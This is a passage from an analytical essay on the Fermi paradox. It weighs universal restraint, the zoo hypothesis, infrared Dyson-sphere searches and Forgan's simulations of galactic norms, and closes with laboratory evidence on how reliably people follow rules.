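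*The 'Great Silence'*, an online summary of Brin's review, describes the principle he started from, which he called non-exclusiveness. It holds that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. A fleet of deadly probes was one mechanism that met his requirements. Suppose that one species in 10,000 is so afraid of rivals that it sends out machines to destroy any civilisation that starts using radio. The other 9,999 then fall silent without agreeing to anything. This kind of silence needs only one violent species, but silence that depended on a shared rule of restraint would end if any species refused to follow it.

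In his paper, Hanson recast the argument as a question about probabilities. Dead matter must pass through a series of steps to become a civilisation that spreads visibly across the universe, including the origin of life, complex cells, tool-using animals and the decision to expand. The observable universe contains about a billion trillion stars, and as far as anyone can tell, nothing at any of them has completed every step. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable. Hanson called the combined improbability of all the steps the Great Filter.

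Hanson accepted that peaceful or contented civilisations could account for a small part of the filter. To account for much of it, civilisations like ours would have to become peaceful or contented with "very high reliability", and he found that Sagan, Newman and others gave no reason to expect that. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a civilisation at our stage would go on to expand would reduce a billion trillion candidates only to a million billion. Most of the filter would still have to lie elsewhere, and Hanson thought it most likely lay in the steps in the biological evolution of life and intelligence.

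Hanson also questioned whether the selection that Sagan and Newman described would work. It assumes that a civilisation which loses its aggression also loses its interest in settling new places. Hanson knew of no such link, apart from the tendency of groups that are powerful for a time to be more aggressive and to settle more places. Even if a nuclear crisis left only people who preferred to stay at home, a few of their descendants would differ, and those who spread would leave more descendants than the rest. Brin similarly argues in *Xenology*, a popular article, that settlers who restrain themselves cannot impose restraint on others who travel far away, and that a selfish group is likely to expand faster.

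Even without these problems, the selection would have to be almost perfect. If 1,000 aggressive civilisations arise, each must have a 99.93 per cent chance of destroying itself for an even chance that none survives. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), by the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues, adds that the danger of extinction is greatest while a species lives on one planet. A self-sufficient colony could repopulate the home world after a disaster, and colonies around several stars would survive a war in any one system. An aggressive civilisation would therefore have to destroy itself before it founded its first self-sufficient colony.

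Wright and colleagues call it a "monocultural fallacy" to apply one culture's motive to every culture of every species, and they extended this charge to civilisations that have already spread. People can share a culture only if they can coordinate, and colonies many light years apart cannot. No ruler could control colonies so far away that a message would take longer than a lifetime to reach them. Within a species, too, some groups may act even if most members have no interest. Wright and colleagues point out that European culture before the 15th century had little inclination to cross the Atlantic, but groups of Europeans did so twice.

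This is a good objection to simply assuming a shared motive, but it does not rule out a common cause. Wright and colleagues themselves say that faster-than-light communication, if physics allowed it, could hold a galaxy-wide culture together. The second half of Sagan and Newman's proposal, in which careful civilisations suppress others' probes, does not need a shared culture, but it does need somebody to be present wherever a probe might appear. Hanson expected that keeping "poachers" out of a preserve would take substantial resources, given the size of space, and that a power with machines in every system would have little reason not to settle there as well. This explanation of why nobody has expanded therefore comes close to assuming that somebody has, because the civilisations suppressing probes would have to operate throughout the Galaxy.

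### Uniform behaviour without a norm

Physical limits can make all civilisations behave alike without any shared motive. Drake (1985) discussed possible unknown hazards to travel, such as centimetre-wide grains drifting between the stars, which could destroy a ship moving at a few per cent of the speed of light. Such grains would stop peaceful and aggressive civilisations equally. But he added that studies of meteors gave no sign of them in the inner solar system.

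In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), the astronomer Robin Corbet proposes a more general limit. He suggests that technology levels off everywhere somewhat beyond our own level, without faster-than-light travel or vast structures around stars, and that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations at about this level, with 100,000 as an illustrative figure. If the laws of nature set the limit, it applies to all of them, however different their biology and social systems. No civilisation would then be able to breach a norm against the largest engineering projects.

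The limit does not rule out probes, because Corbet accepts that technology not far beyond today's may be enough to reach the nearest stars. He suggests that civilisations stop exploring because they fear what self-replicating machines might turn into, and because they get bored once they have met perhaps 100 others at the same level and learn little from the next one. In his model, a civilisation whose probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light meets its hundredth neighbour after about 1.85 million years, having explored 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

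Corbet says that boredom may be the weakest link in his argument, since it requires every civilisation to lose interest. If there are 100,000 independent civilisations, each must have less than a 0.0007 per cent chance of continuing to explore for there to be an even chance that they all stop. Boredom also leaves Fact A partly unexplained. If 100,000 civilisations each explore 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy, an average star lies within the range of about 100 of them. Their probes must therefore have missed the solar system, moved on, or escaped our notice. Alternatively, Corbet suggests, civilisations may usually detect one another's stray radio signals first and never bother to send probes.

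Other writers have suggested that growth limits itself. In 1981, Newman and Sagan modelled settlement as a slow diffusion driven by population pressure, and found that a civilisation with no population growth might need 10 billion years to fill the Galaxy. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that civilisations which grow fast collapse, so those that last must grow slowly or not at all. Such selection would act on every civilisation without a shared norm.

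Wright and colleagues reply that settlement doesn't have to depend on population pressure, and that slow growth still leaves plenty of time. They imagine a civilisation whose ships never improve and travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. Each colony launches one ship every 10,000 years, for whatever reason. Because stars drift past one another, each colony keeps coming within range of new ones, and the Galaxy fills up in at most a billion years. To prevent this, every colony would have to collapse before launching a single successful ship, or every stable colony would have to refuse to launch one. The first would take far more than a tendency for fast growth to end badly, and the second would require universal restraint.

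### How silence changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should change anyone's mind. Let M be the hypothesis that the Galaxy contains 1,000 other civilisations able to expand, E the hypothesis that it contains none, and S the silence. Then

P(M | S) / P(E | S) = [P(M) / P(E)] × [P(S | M) / P(S | E)]

The left side gives the odds of M against E after taking the silence into account. The first term on the right gives the odds beforehand, and the second compares how likely silence is under each hypothesis. An empty Galaxy is certain to be silent, so P(S | E) is 1. If we assume for now that we would notice any breach, P(S | M) is the chance that none of the 1,000 civilisations breaks the rule.

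With an average breach probability of 1 per cent, that chance is 0.00004 if the civilisations are independent. If they share an unknown breach probability drawn from the Beta(1, 99) distribution used earlier, it is 0.09, so correlation weakens the evidence against M about 2,000-fold. Under Beta(0.01, 0.99), which puts most of its weight on breach probabilities extremely close to zero, the chance is 0.93, and silence is hardly evidence against M.

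The next table shows the probability of M given the silence for three starting probabilities of M, on the assumption that either M or E is true.

| Probability of M beforehand | Independent, q = 1% | Shared q from Beta(1, 99) | Shared q from Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.004% | 8% | 48% |
| 80% | 0.02% | 26% | 79% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 90% | 99% |

Hart's argument belongs in the first column. Someone who starts out 99 per cent sure that the Galaxy is full of civilisations, and who thinks they act independently, should end up more than 99 per cent sure that it is empty. A believer in universal restraint needs a prior like the one in the last column, Beta(0.01, 0.99). That prior expresses 87 per cent confidence that every civilisation has less than a one-in-a-million chance of breaching the norm, and this confidence needs some justification beyond the fact that it would make the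 silence unsurprising.

The silence of the sky can provide some evidence for universal restraint, but only over other hypotheses in which the Galaxy has many civilisations. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to an empty Galaxy, 45 per cent to 1,000 independent civilisations and 5 per cent to 1,000 civilisations that some common cause restrains completely. Silence nearly rules out the independent civilisations, which raises the chance of an empty Galaxy to 91 per cent and of universal restraint to 9 per cent. If there are many civilisations, it is now almost certain that something restrains them all. But an empty Galaxy is still ten times as likely as universal restraint, as it was at the start, because silence was certain under both hypotheses.

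The calculation changes if some breaches would escape notice. Suppose people on Earth would detect only one breach in 100. The chance that a given civilisation causes a visible breach then falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and even 1,000 independent civilisations have a 90 per cent chance of all appearing silent. The strength of the silence as evidence therefore depends on the kind of breach. Settlers who spread from star to star would be hard to miss if they stayed, but a radio message could easily go undetected. Wright and colleagues regard the failure of radio searches so far as very weak evidence against civilisations that broadcast, because astronomers have covered so few of the possible frequencies, directions and times.

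Humans probably could not have evolved on a planet that others had already settled. Any species that evolves by itself and asks Hart's question will therefore find its own planet unsettled, even if unsettled planets are rare. People disagree about how much this weakens Fact A as evidence. Wright and colleagues point out that the difficulty is smaller for other galaxies, because our existence does not depend on whether anyone has settled them.

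### An empty Galaxy, or distant neighbours

We would observe silence whether every civilisation restrained itself or the Galaxy was empty, so how strongly silence supports universal restraint depends on how likely an empty Galaxy was to begin with. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed that this method is misleading when people use a single best guess for each factor.

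"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simple example. Suppose a civilisation arises at a star only if nine conditions hold, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Among 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Now suppose the nine probabilities are unknown, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The expected number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21 per cent, because the product is tiny when several of the factors are small. Uncertainty about a shared breach probability made unanimous restraint more likely for the same reason.

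The real uncertainties are much larger, particularly for the origin of life, where plausible estimates differ by many powers of ten. After allowing for these uncertainties and for the failure to find anyone, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. These ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on assumptions about biology. Even at the low figures, an empty Galaxy needs no special explanation, whereas universal restraint requires both many civilisations and a cause that holds all of them back.

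Universal restraint remains possible under Sandberg and colleagues' result. Defenders of restraint can reply that if life is common, an empty Galaxy becomes less likely and restraint more likely. Hanson noted that finding life that arose independently on Mars would suggest that the first steps of the filter are easy, so more of the filter would have to lie in later steps. Restraint would still be only one of several explanations that allow life to be common. Another is that intelligence rarely evolves.

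Civilisations might also be expanding too far away for us to have seen them yet. Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson developed this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They distinguish "loud" civilisations, which expand rapidly and visibly change the regions they occupy, from "quiet" ones, which do not. Hanson also calls the loud ones "grabby". The model starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early, since many stars will shine for trillions of years. One explanation is that loud civilisations will fill the universe before long, so species like ours can appear only early on. If they expand at close to the speed of light, the light that would reveal them arrives only shortly before they do. In the model, loud civilisations can therefore occupy over 40 per cent of the universe's volume today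 without our seeing any.

In this model, restraint only has to cover the region from which a breach could already have reached us or become visible, which is a much weaker requirement than universal restraint. But if quiet civilisations sometimes become loud, the chance of that change must be below about one in 10,000 for even one other quiet civilisation ever to have been active in our Galaxy. That means at least 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one. By the same proportion, a crowded but restrained Galaxy, with 1,000 quiet civilisations over its history, would require a breach probability near one in 10 million.

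These figures depend on the assumptions that loud civilisations change what they occupy in ways we could see, and that our early arrival needs explaining. Someone who rejects either can reject the ratio. But the model shows a third possibility besides the usual two of universal restraint and a lifeless universe, which is that expansion could be common in the universe as a whole and still be absent from everything we have observed.

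### What searches for waste heat have found

Searches for energy use test one part of this picture directly. A civilisation that collects a large share of its star's light, perhaps with a swarm of orbiting panels called a Dyson sphere, has to release the same amount of energy, most naturally as heat. At temperatures comfortable for humans, that heat would appear as infrared radiation, which astronomers can look for even if no one is trying to communicate.

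The effect could be very large. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* gives the brightness at long infrared wavelengths, compared with that of an undisturbed star or galaxy, as roughly

1 − α + γ (T* / T_waste)³

Here α is the fraction of starlight that the civilisation collects, γ is its waste heat as a fraction of all the starlight, T* is the temperature of the stars and T_waste is the temperature of the waste heat. With α and γ both at 0.15, stars at 4,000 kelvin and waste heat at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the result is about 580. Visible light would dim by only 15 per cent, while the long-wavelength infrared would become hundreds of times brighter. The main difficulty is that dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared.

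The first large searches used IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983. Jun Jugaku and colleagues examined 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years and later another 180, and found no convincing Dyson spheres, according to Wright and colleagues. Richard Carrigan checked about 11,000 infrared sources and found only a few weak candidates, the best of which was probably a distant red giant. James Annis looked at visible light instead, searching 57 spiral and 106 elliptical galaxies for any missing at least three-quarters of their expected starlight. He found none that he could not explain naturally.

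The WISE satellite, launched in 2009, was about 1,000 times as sensitive as IRAS. Wright and colleagues first found from its all-sky survey that civilisations using about as much energy as all their galaxy's starlight are very rare in the nearby universe. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues studied about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared heat. Fifty gave off enough infrared that the figure could be above half, but dust could also explain this.

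The latest results for single stars are less clear. Corbet reports that Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg (2024) found 54 stars with unexplained infrared light, and that Matías Suazo and colleagues (2024) identified seven Dyson sphere candidates in a similar search. Andrew Blain questioned the candidates in the same year and doubted whether astronomers could detect such structures this way. Corbet expects none to be confirmed.

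Each galaxy is almost a separate trial of Hart's argument. If a typical galaxy contains 1,000 civilisations, 100,000 galaxies contain 100 million. With an average breach probability of 1 per cent, the chance that all of them refrain from using most of their galaxy's starlight is about one in a million under Beta(1, 99) and 0.83 under Beta(0.01, 0.99). The survey therefore counts heavily against weak correlation, but only slightly against a common cause that stops nearly everyone. Such a cause could be a physical limit like Corbet's or a lack of any use for that much energy. An absence of civilisations would also explain the result, provided that they are rare in other galaxies too.

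But a civilisation could expand a long way without using nearly that much energy. Suppose every star in a galaxy like ours had a colony that used as much power as all the sunlight falling on the Earth, about 10,000 times what humanity uses today. Together, the colonies would use only about a billionth of the galaxy's starlight, so WISE would detect nothing unusual even though the civilisation had reached every star. The searches would also miss a civilisation that got rid of its waste heat at very low temperatures or in some form other than heat. They could not detect a few small probes or a message sent to Earth, which are the breaches that matter most for a rule against contact.

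## Simulations of a norm spreading through the Galaxy

Civilisations must come to share a rule against contact before they can all keep it. Thomas Hair and the astronomer Duncan Forgan tested the zoo hypothesis by using computer simulations to examine whether such a rule could spread among civilisations that arise at different times and in different places.

### What the zoo hypothesis requires

John Ball's *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) suggested that extraterrestrial intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that it has set aside the region around us as a wilderness area or zoo. According to a passage that IFLScience quotes, the animals in a perfect zoo do not interact with their keepers or know that they have any.

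Ball's original argument relied more on power than on agreement. He reasoned that civilisations on Earth that fall behind in technology are eventually destroyed, tamed or assimilated. *The Zoo Hypothesis* (Felton, 2023) quotes his conclusion that only the most advanced civilisations matter, because they will be "in some sense, in control of the universe".

Ball also offered a motive that many civilisations might share. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence: Where Is Everybody?* (1985), he cited an argument by Kuiper and Morris that full contact with a superior civilisation would end our own development, because that civilisation could teach us whatever we had been about to discover. Ball thought this would be a loss for both sides. But he thought the most likely situation was a mixture of civilisations that behaved differently. One might be watching us discreetly, while another was too primitive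 to know that we exist.

The zoo hypothesis does not always require all civilisations to share a motive. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) allows for a zoo kept by "one or more" civilisations, and a single keeper needs nobody's agreement. A shared motive is necessary only when several civilisations could make contact and none can stop the others.

### A first civilisation with time to spare

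Hair (2011) proposed in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* that all civilisations might follow the lead of a particularly distinguished one. The first to arise is the obvious candidate, because it could be present when each of the others emerged and guide them towards a common culture.

For this to work, the first civilisation needs a long head start. Hair drew the arrival times of civilisations at random from a normal distribution, counting a civilisation as having arrived when it could first receive interstellar messages, for example by building a radio telescope. Most arrivals then fall near the average and very few come early, so the earliest ones tend to be far apart. According to Forgan, Hair found that the first civilisation could have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. Forgan repeated the simulation with 10,000 runs instead of Hair's 100, and the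 longest wait for a second civilisation was about 2 billion years. By comparison, Hart's settlers would have needed less than a million years to cross most of the Galaxy.

Halving the assumed spread of arrival times would halve these gaps. The simulation also shows only that the first civilisation would have had an opportunity to influence the others, not that it would survive long enough to do so or would want to keep them away from young planets.

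### Forgan's test of the chain

Hair's simulation left out distance. If two civilisations arise on opposite sides of the Galaxy at nearly the same time, the earlier one cannot influence the later one before it emerges, because no signal travels faster than light. Forgan combined time and distance in a single number:

H = c²(t₂ − t₁)² − d²

Here t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times of the two civilisations, d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the earlier civilisation can reach the later one before it is able to receive messages. If H is zero, the signal arrives just as the later civilisation becomes able to receive it. If H is negative, the later civilisation emerges before the signal arrives and may already have its own policy on contact by the time it hears from anyone.

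Suppose two civilisations are 30,000 light years apart. If the second emerges 50,000 years after the first, H is positive and a signal from the first can arrive 20,000 years before the second emerges. If the second emerges 20,000 years after the first, H is negative and the signal arrives at least 10,000 years after the second emerges.

Forgan calculated H for each civilisation and the next one to arrive. If every value is positive, each civilisation can pass its culture to the next, in what he calls a chain of culture. He chose this test because nobody knows how long civilisations last, so he did not want to rely on any one of them surviving throughout.

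His simpler model places civilisations at random in a flat ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy, a region that includes the Sun. The average arrival time is 13 billion years, slightly less than the age of the universe. He ran the model 10,000 times for each of five combinations of population size and spread. He reported that in all five, H averaged about zero and kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain broke repeatedly.

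Forgan then ran a more detailed simulation of the Galaxy's stars, planets and life, 30 times under each of two sets of assumptions. In the "Rare Earth" version, complex life needs strict conditions and civilisations are few. The gaps between arrivals reached about 300 million years, yet H was negative at least once in every run. In the more crowded "baseline" version, H was negative for most of the Galaxy's history and the chain never became established.

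However, the published values of H appear to contain a mistake in units. Forgan measures distance in kiloparsecs, each about 3,260 light years, and time in millions of years. He says an H of about 2,000 gives one civilisation roughly 50 million years to signal to the next before it emerges. But the square root of 2,000 square kiloparsecs is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in about 146,000 years.

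This matters because light crosses the Galaxy quickly compared with the time between most arrivals. No two points in the ring are more than about 59,000 light years apart, so a link can break only if two civilisations emerge within 59,000 years of each other. The next table gives the average number of broken links that the simpler model should produce when signals travel at the speed of light.

| Civilisations | Standard deviation of arrival times | Average number of broken links | Chance of an unbroken chain |
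|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 billion years | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 billion years | 6 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 billion years | 600 | effectively zero |
| 10,000 | 1 billion years | 900 | effectively zero |
| 10,000 | 0.65 billion years | 1,300 | effectively zero |

Forgan's conclusion therefore holds for 1,000 civilisations or more, but a chain of 100 would usually remain intact. It is unclear whether all 30 of the "Rare Earth" runs would still contain a break.

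The corrected figures support his finding that crowding makes the chain weaker. Civilisations in a crowded Galaxy have closer neighbours, but the next civilisation to arise is usually not a neighbour and could be anywhere in the ring. With ten times as many civilisations, the gaps between arrivals are a tenth as long, while the typical distance from one arrival to the next stays the same. Each link is then about ten times as likely to break, and there are ten times as many links.

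The chain is weaker still if a norm can spread only through visits. Forgan puts the human speed record at about a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, a journey of 30,000 light years would take 3 billion years. Hart's ships would take 300,000 years.

A civilisation that misses the message from its immediate predecessor could hear one from an older civilisation that is still broadcasting. Forgan accepts that one early and very long-lived civilisation could repair a broken chain in this way. He considers such a civilisation improbable, although in a universe with enough galaxies, a few would have one.

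### One club or several cliques

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan dropped the chain and instead counted how many separate groups of civilisations would form. Each civilisation now had a limited lifetime as well as an arrival time and a position. His procedure was as follows:

1. Put the civilisations in order of arrival and make the first one the leader of a group.
2. Add every later civilisation that the leader's signal could have reached before it emerged, provided that the two could communicate before either died out.
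3. Make the earliest civilisation left over the leader of a new group, and repeat until every civilisation belongs to one.

If a simulation produces one group, all the civilisations could have grown up under the influence of the same leader, in what Forgan calls a Galactic Club. If it produces several groups, the Galaxy contains cliques that may have different norms.

Forgan ran the procedure 30 times for each combination of settings. With lifetimes of 100,000 years, the civilisations formed about three groups at best, and only when there were more than 1,000 of them and their arrival times had a standard deviation of just 1 million years. When he raised the standard deviation to 100 million years, every civilisation was in a group of its own unless there were more than 300 of them. With the population fixed at 500, he reported that a single group formed only when civilisations lasted more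 than about 250,000 years on average.

The paper's abstract sets a much stricter condition, an average lifetime of several million years, which is easier to reconcile with the procedure. A signal in this model needs 65,000 years to cross the region, so a leader that lasts 250,000 years can reach only civilisations that emerge within about 315,000 years of it. With a standard deviation of 1 million years, 500 arrivals typically span about 6 million years, so one leader would have to last about that long to reach them all. By the same reasoning, lifetimes of 0.1 million years should produce dozens of groups rather than three.

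On either figure, a single club is unlikely unless civilisations last a very long time or nearly all arise together. Forgan doubts that they arise together, because something would have to synchronise biological evolution across the Galaxy. Gamma-ray bursts might reset life on many planets at once, but each could sterilise planets only within several thousand light years.

Forgan also concludes that a single ancient, long-lived civilisation would not unite the Galaxy, although his earlier paper had allowed that it might. He tested this idea with a low average lifetime and a large spread, which does not guarantee that the first civilisation is long-lived. If the first civilisation arose at least 65,000 years before the second and never stopped broadcasting, its signal could reach the home of every later civilisation before that civilisation emerged. Hair's proposal therefore remains possible,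 but the first civilisation would have to last for as long as new ones kept arising.

### Hearing a norm and keeping it

In both of Forgan's papers, a civilisation counts as connected if it could have received a signal in time. He reasons that it cannot then develop its own customs about contact without being influenced by older ones. That is plausible, but a civilisation may hear about a rule and reject it. If each of 500 civilisations in a single group independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting the rule, there is only a 0.7 per cent chance that they all do. Civilisations must form a single group for a norm from one source to reach each of them before it emerges, but this does not guarantee that they will all show restraint.

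Restraint is still possible with several groups, because they could meet later and negotiate a common policy, but they would start out with different views. Forgan adds that a group's norms can change as new members join or conditions become harder, so a group that once took its treaties seriously might later abandon them.

In the 2016 simulations, a single club forms only if there are a relatively large number of civilisations, but each additional member is one more that could break the rule.

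The zoo hypothesis also conflicts with how norms spread in these simulations. A norm spreads because newcomers hear from older civilisations as soon as they can receive messages, but a zoo's keepers are supposed to stay silent. Humans have had radio telescopes for decades without hearing from anybody. As de Magalhães notes, people have also sent messages, beginning with one from the Arecibo telescope in 1974. Forgan's procedure could still place humans in an older civilisation's group, because it requires only that a signal could have reached us in time, not that anybody sent one.

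If the keepers treat other young civilisations the same way, each one goes through a period when it can transmit but has never heard of the rule. Two of them could then discover each other by accident, and the silence would end even though no civilisation that knew the rule had broken it. The keepers would have to block such messages or hope that young civilisations were always too far apart to notice one another.

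### Enforcement by a dominant civilisation

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) reviewed the proposed answers to the Fermi question and rejected all but two: either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they are deliberately hiding from us. They called this choice "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing".

They also pointed out that the zoo hypothesis would require independently evolved civilisations to all agree on the same rules, and perhaps to keep them for billions of years, to explain why nobody has interfered with life on Earth (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?*, 2024). Agreement among Earth's present neighbours would not be enough. Brin had pointed out that stars orbit the Galaxy at different rates, so different civilisations would be nearest to us at different times.

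The astronomer Amri Wandel suggests that if aliens are interested mainly in technological societies, they may have had to hide from us for only a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. At a constant breach rate, shortening the period from a billion years to 1,000 reduces the expected number of breaches by a factor of a million. But this explains only why nobody has contacted us recently, not why nobody settled the Earth during the billions of years when it had life but no technology.

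The other solution Crawford and Schulze-Makuch considered is enforcement. According to Centauri Dreams, they cited Ronald Bracewell's idea of a "pre-emptive civilisation", which arises first and imposes its rules on all the others. Forgan similarly concluded in 2016 that if the zoo hypothesis is correct and depends on one culture throughout the Galaxy, some group most likely imposed that culture by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of others.

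Enforcement by a stronger civilisation greatly reduces the number of civilisations that have to want restraint. A civilisation that would like to contact Earth but expects a stronger one to stop it is obeying something closer to a law than a norm. If the enforcer can stop every attempt, N falls to one, or to the number of factions within the enforcer that could make contact without permission. A single civilisation's policy then explains the lack of contact, and the others' restraint is no longer evidence that they share its values. Ball proposed something close to this in 1973, and it avoids the objection that all civilisations would have to think alike.

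The enforcer might not need to control the whole Galaxy. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues that if civilisations use probes that copy themselves, Earth could lie within a zone controlled by a single civilisation. The paper suggests that this weakens some objections to the zoo hypothesis. It weakens objections about visitors if the controlling civilisation can keep them out, but a civilisation in the next zone could still send a message.

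An enforcer would find messages much harder to stop than ships. If Hart's figure of 100 stars within 20 light years is typical, a reserve with a radius of 100 light years contains about 12,500 stars, and the enforcer would have to watch them all as well as the border. It might intercept a slow ship, but nothing can overtake a radio signal, so the enforcer would have to stop the sender beforehand or block the signal near Earth. An enforcer whose nearest outpost was 1,000 light years from the sender would learn of the breach 1,000 years after it happened.

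Threats would reduce the need for interception, but only if others knew about them. The writer James Cambias makes this point in a blog post, *The Zoo Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that shooting at approaching starships is a clumsy way to tell their owners to keep out, and could start a war with a civilisation that controls many systems. The keepers would therefore need to surround each zoo with warning beacons that travellers could detect from far away. They might hide a zoo's own beacons from the young civilisation inside it, but not the beacons around other zoos. If there are many zoos, astronomers on Earth should be able to detect some of these signals. The keepers could avoid this by using signals that only advanced civilisations can receive, but they would then have to be sure that every potential intruder was advanced enough to receive them.

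In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan notes that a neighbouring group might ignore the local signs anyway. If humans are latecomers to a populous Galaxy, several groups may already know about us, and one that rejects the ban could contact us unless someone can stop it. Hanson's doubt also applies, since a power with machines around every star would have little reason to leave planets unsettled. A dominant civilisation could enforce contact or settlement just as easily as a ban, so its ability to punish does not explain why it would choose a ban.

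The enforcer must also keep its own rule. If it reconsiders the policy every 10,000 years and has a 99.9 per cent chance of renewing it each time, the chance that the policy lasts 100 million years is about 0.005 per cent. A long-lived machine that never reconsiders might do better, but if the enforcer has colonies many light years apart, a dissident colony could send a message before the central authority knew anything was wrong. Enforcement therefore solves the problem of disagreement among civilisations only if something prevents disagreement within the enforcing civilisation.

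Crawford and Schulze-Makuch disagree about which of their two answers is right. Williams (2024), in *After all of this time searching for aliens*, reports that Crawford thinks extraterrestrial intelligence more likely does not exist, while Schulze-Makuch favours the zoo hypothesis. Schulze-Makuch cannot believe that humans are so rare, and he gives some weight to reports of unidentified aerial phenomena, although he says they can't support a true scientific argument. He also expects the zoo's keepers to make mistakes, and has bet Crawford a bottle of whiskey that proof may come within 15 years. But if mistakes are that likely, it is harder to explain why nobody has noticed one already.

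By 2026 Crawford had become more critical of the zoo hypothesis, writing that it appears incompatible with civilisations being common, since there is no reason to assume that they would all keep the same rules. He calculated that under the most optimistic assumptions, one civilisation arises in the Galaxy each year, or about 10 billion over its history. If all of them could have contacted or settled the Earth and they acted independently, the chance of any one doing so would have to be below about seven in 100 billion for there to be at least an even chance that none did.

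Crawford also points out that no agreement or enforcer could easily control the debris that any spacefaring civilisation produces. Starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space, and some would drift into the Solar System even if every civilisation obeyed a ban on contact. These pieces could still lie in the soil of the Moon, so he proposes searching lunar and planetary soil for microscopic fragments of unusual alloys. Finding some would not show why their makers had stayed away, but it would be evidence against an empty Galaxy.

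## What experiments show about compliance in groups

Researchers can give people and, more recently, AI systems a rule and see who breaks it, which they cannot do with distant civilisations. Most of these experiments measure average compliance. Some also report enough detail to show how often everyone in a group complied, or how likely that would have been.

### Obeying a rule that protects nobody

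In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) removed most of the usual reasons to comply. Each participant, alone at a computer, moved a circle across the screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The rule, given in the instructions, was to wait until the light turned green, and waiting used up about half of the money. Participants were anonymous, nobody punished those who went through the red light, and breaking the rule harmed no one.

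Of 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 30 per cent broke the rule. Of 2,762 who first answered questions about how the payments worked, 42 per cent broke it, probably because the questions drew attention to the money. In a more abstract version without a traffic light, 40 per cent broke the rule, as did 40 per cent of 103 students in a university laboratory. In repeats of the experiment, 42 per cent of American participants and 45 per cent of Swedish participants broke it.

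Most people therefore gave up about half their money to obey a pointless rule, which is hard to explain if people comply only when it pays. But even the lowest of these breach rates makes it very unlikely that everyone in a group will comply. The participants could not see or influence one another, so we can reasonably treat their decisions as independent. If 30 per cent break the rule, the chance that ten people all comply is 2.8 per cent.

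Bicchieri's account of norms suggests that more people would comply if they expected others to comply and to disapprove of breaches. Gächter and colleagues tested this. People who had not done the task themselves mostly thought that others would disapprove, with 90 per cent rating a breach as socially inappropriate. Their median guess was that 60 per cent of participants would comply, which was about right. The experimenters then asked 159 new participants what they would do if various shares of other people complied:

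| Response | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Always wait at the light | 20% |
| Wait only if enough others do | 31% |
| Never wait | 34% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% |

Even when more than 80 per cent of others complied, only 56 per cent of these participants chose to wait. The figure was 28 per cent when hardly anyone else complied, so expectations clearly matter. But a third of the participants would have broken the rule whatever the others did, so better expectations alone could not have made everyone comply.

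In another experiment, participants did the task three times. On the second attempt, most could see the recorded movements of between one and six earlier participants. Among those who saw nobody else, 77 per cent waited. Seeing one rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced that share by about 8 percentage points, and seeing six out of six break the rule reduced it to 55 per cent. Seeing everyone comply raised it slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also reports that seeing people break a rule leads others to break it.

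This contagion begins only after somebody has broken the rule, so it leads to more breaches but does not itself make unanimity less likely. People who had watched others go through the red light were also more likely to do so later, when they were alone again. In a separate test, seeing breaches made people regard a breach as less inappropriate, although they approved of compliance as much as before.

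The last set of experiments added reasons to comply. In the first variation, the experimenters set aside $1 for the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule. They then added a risk that a rule-breaker would lose all the money from the task. The right-hand column below gives, for each compliance rate, the chance that ten people acting independently would all comply.

| Reasons to comply | Share who broke the rule | Chance that ten people all comply |
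|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 45% | 0.2% |
| Donation at stake | 39% | 0.8% |
| Donation and a 10% risk of penalty | 38% | 0.8% |
| Donation and a 90% risk of penalty | 22% | 8% |

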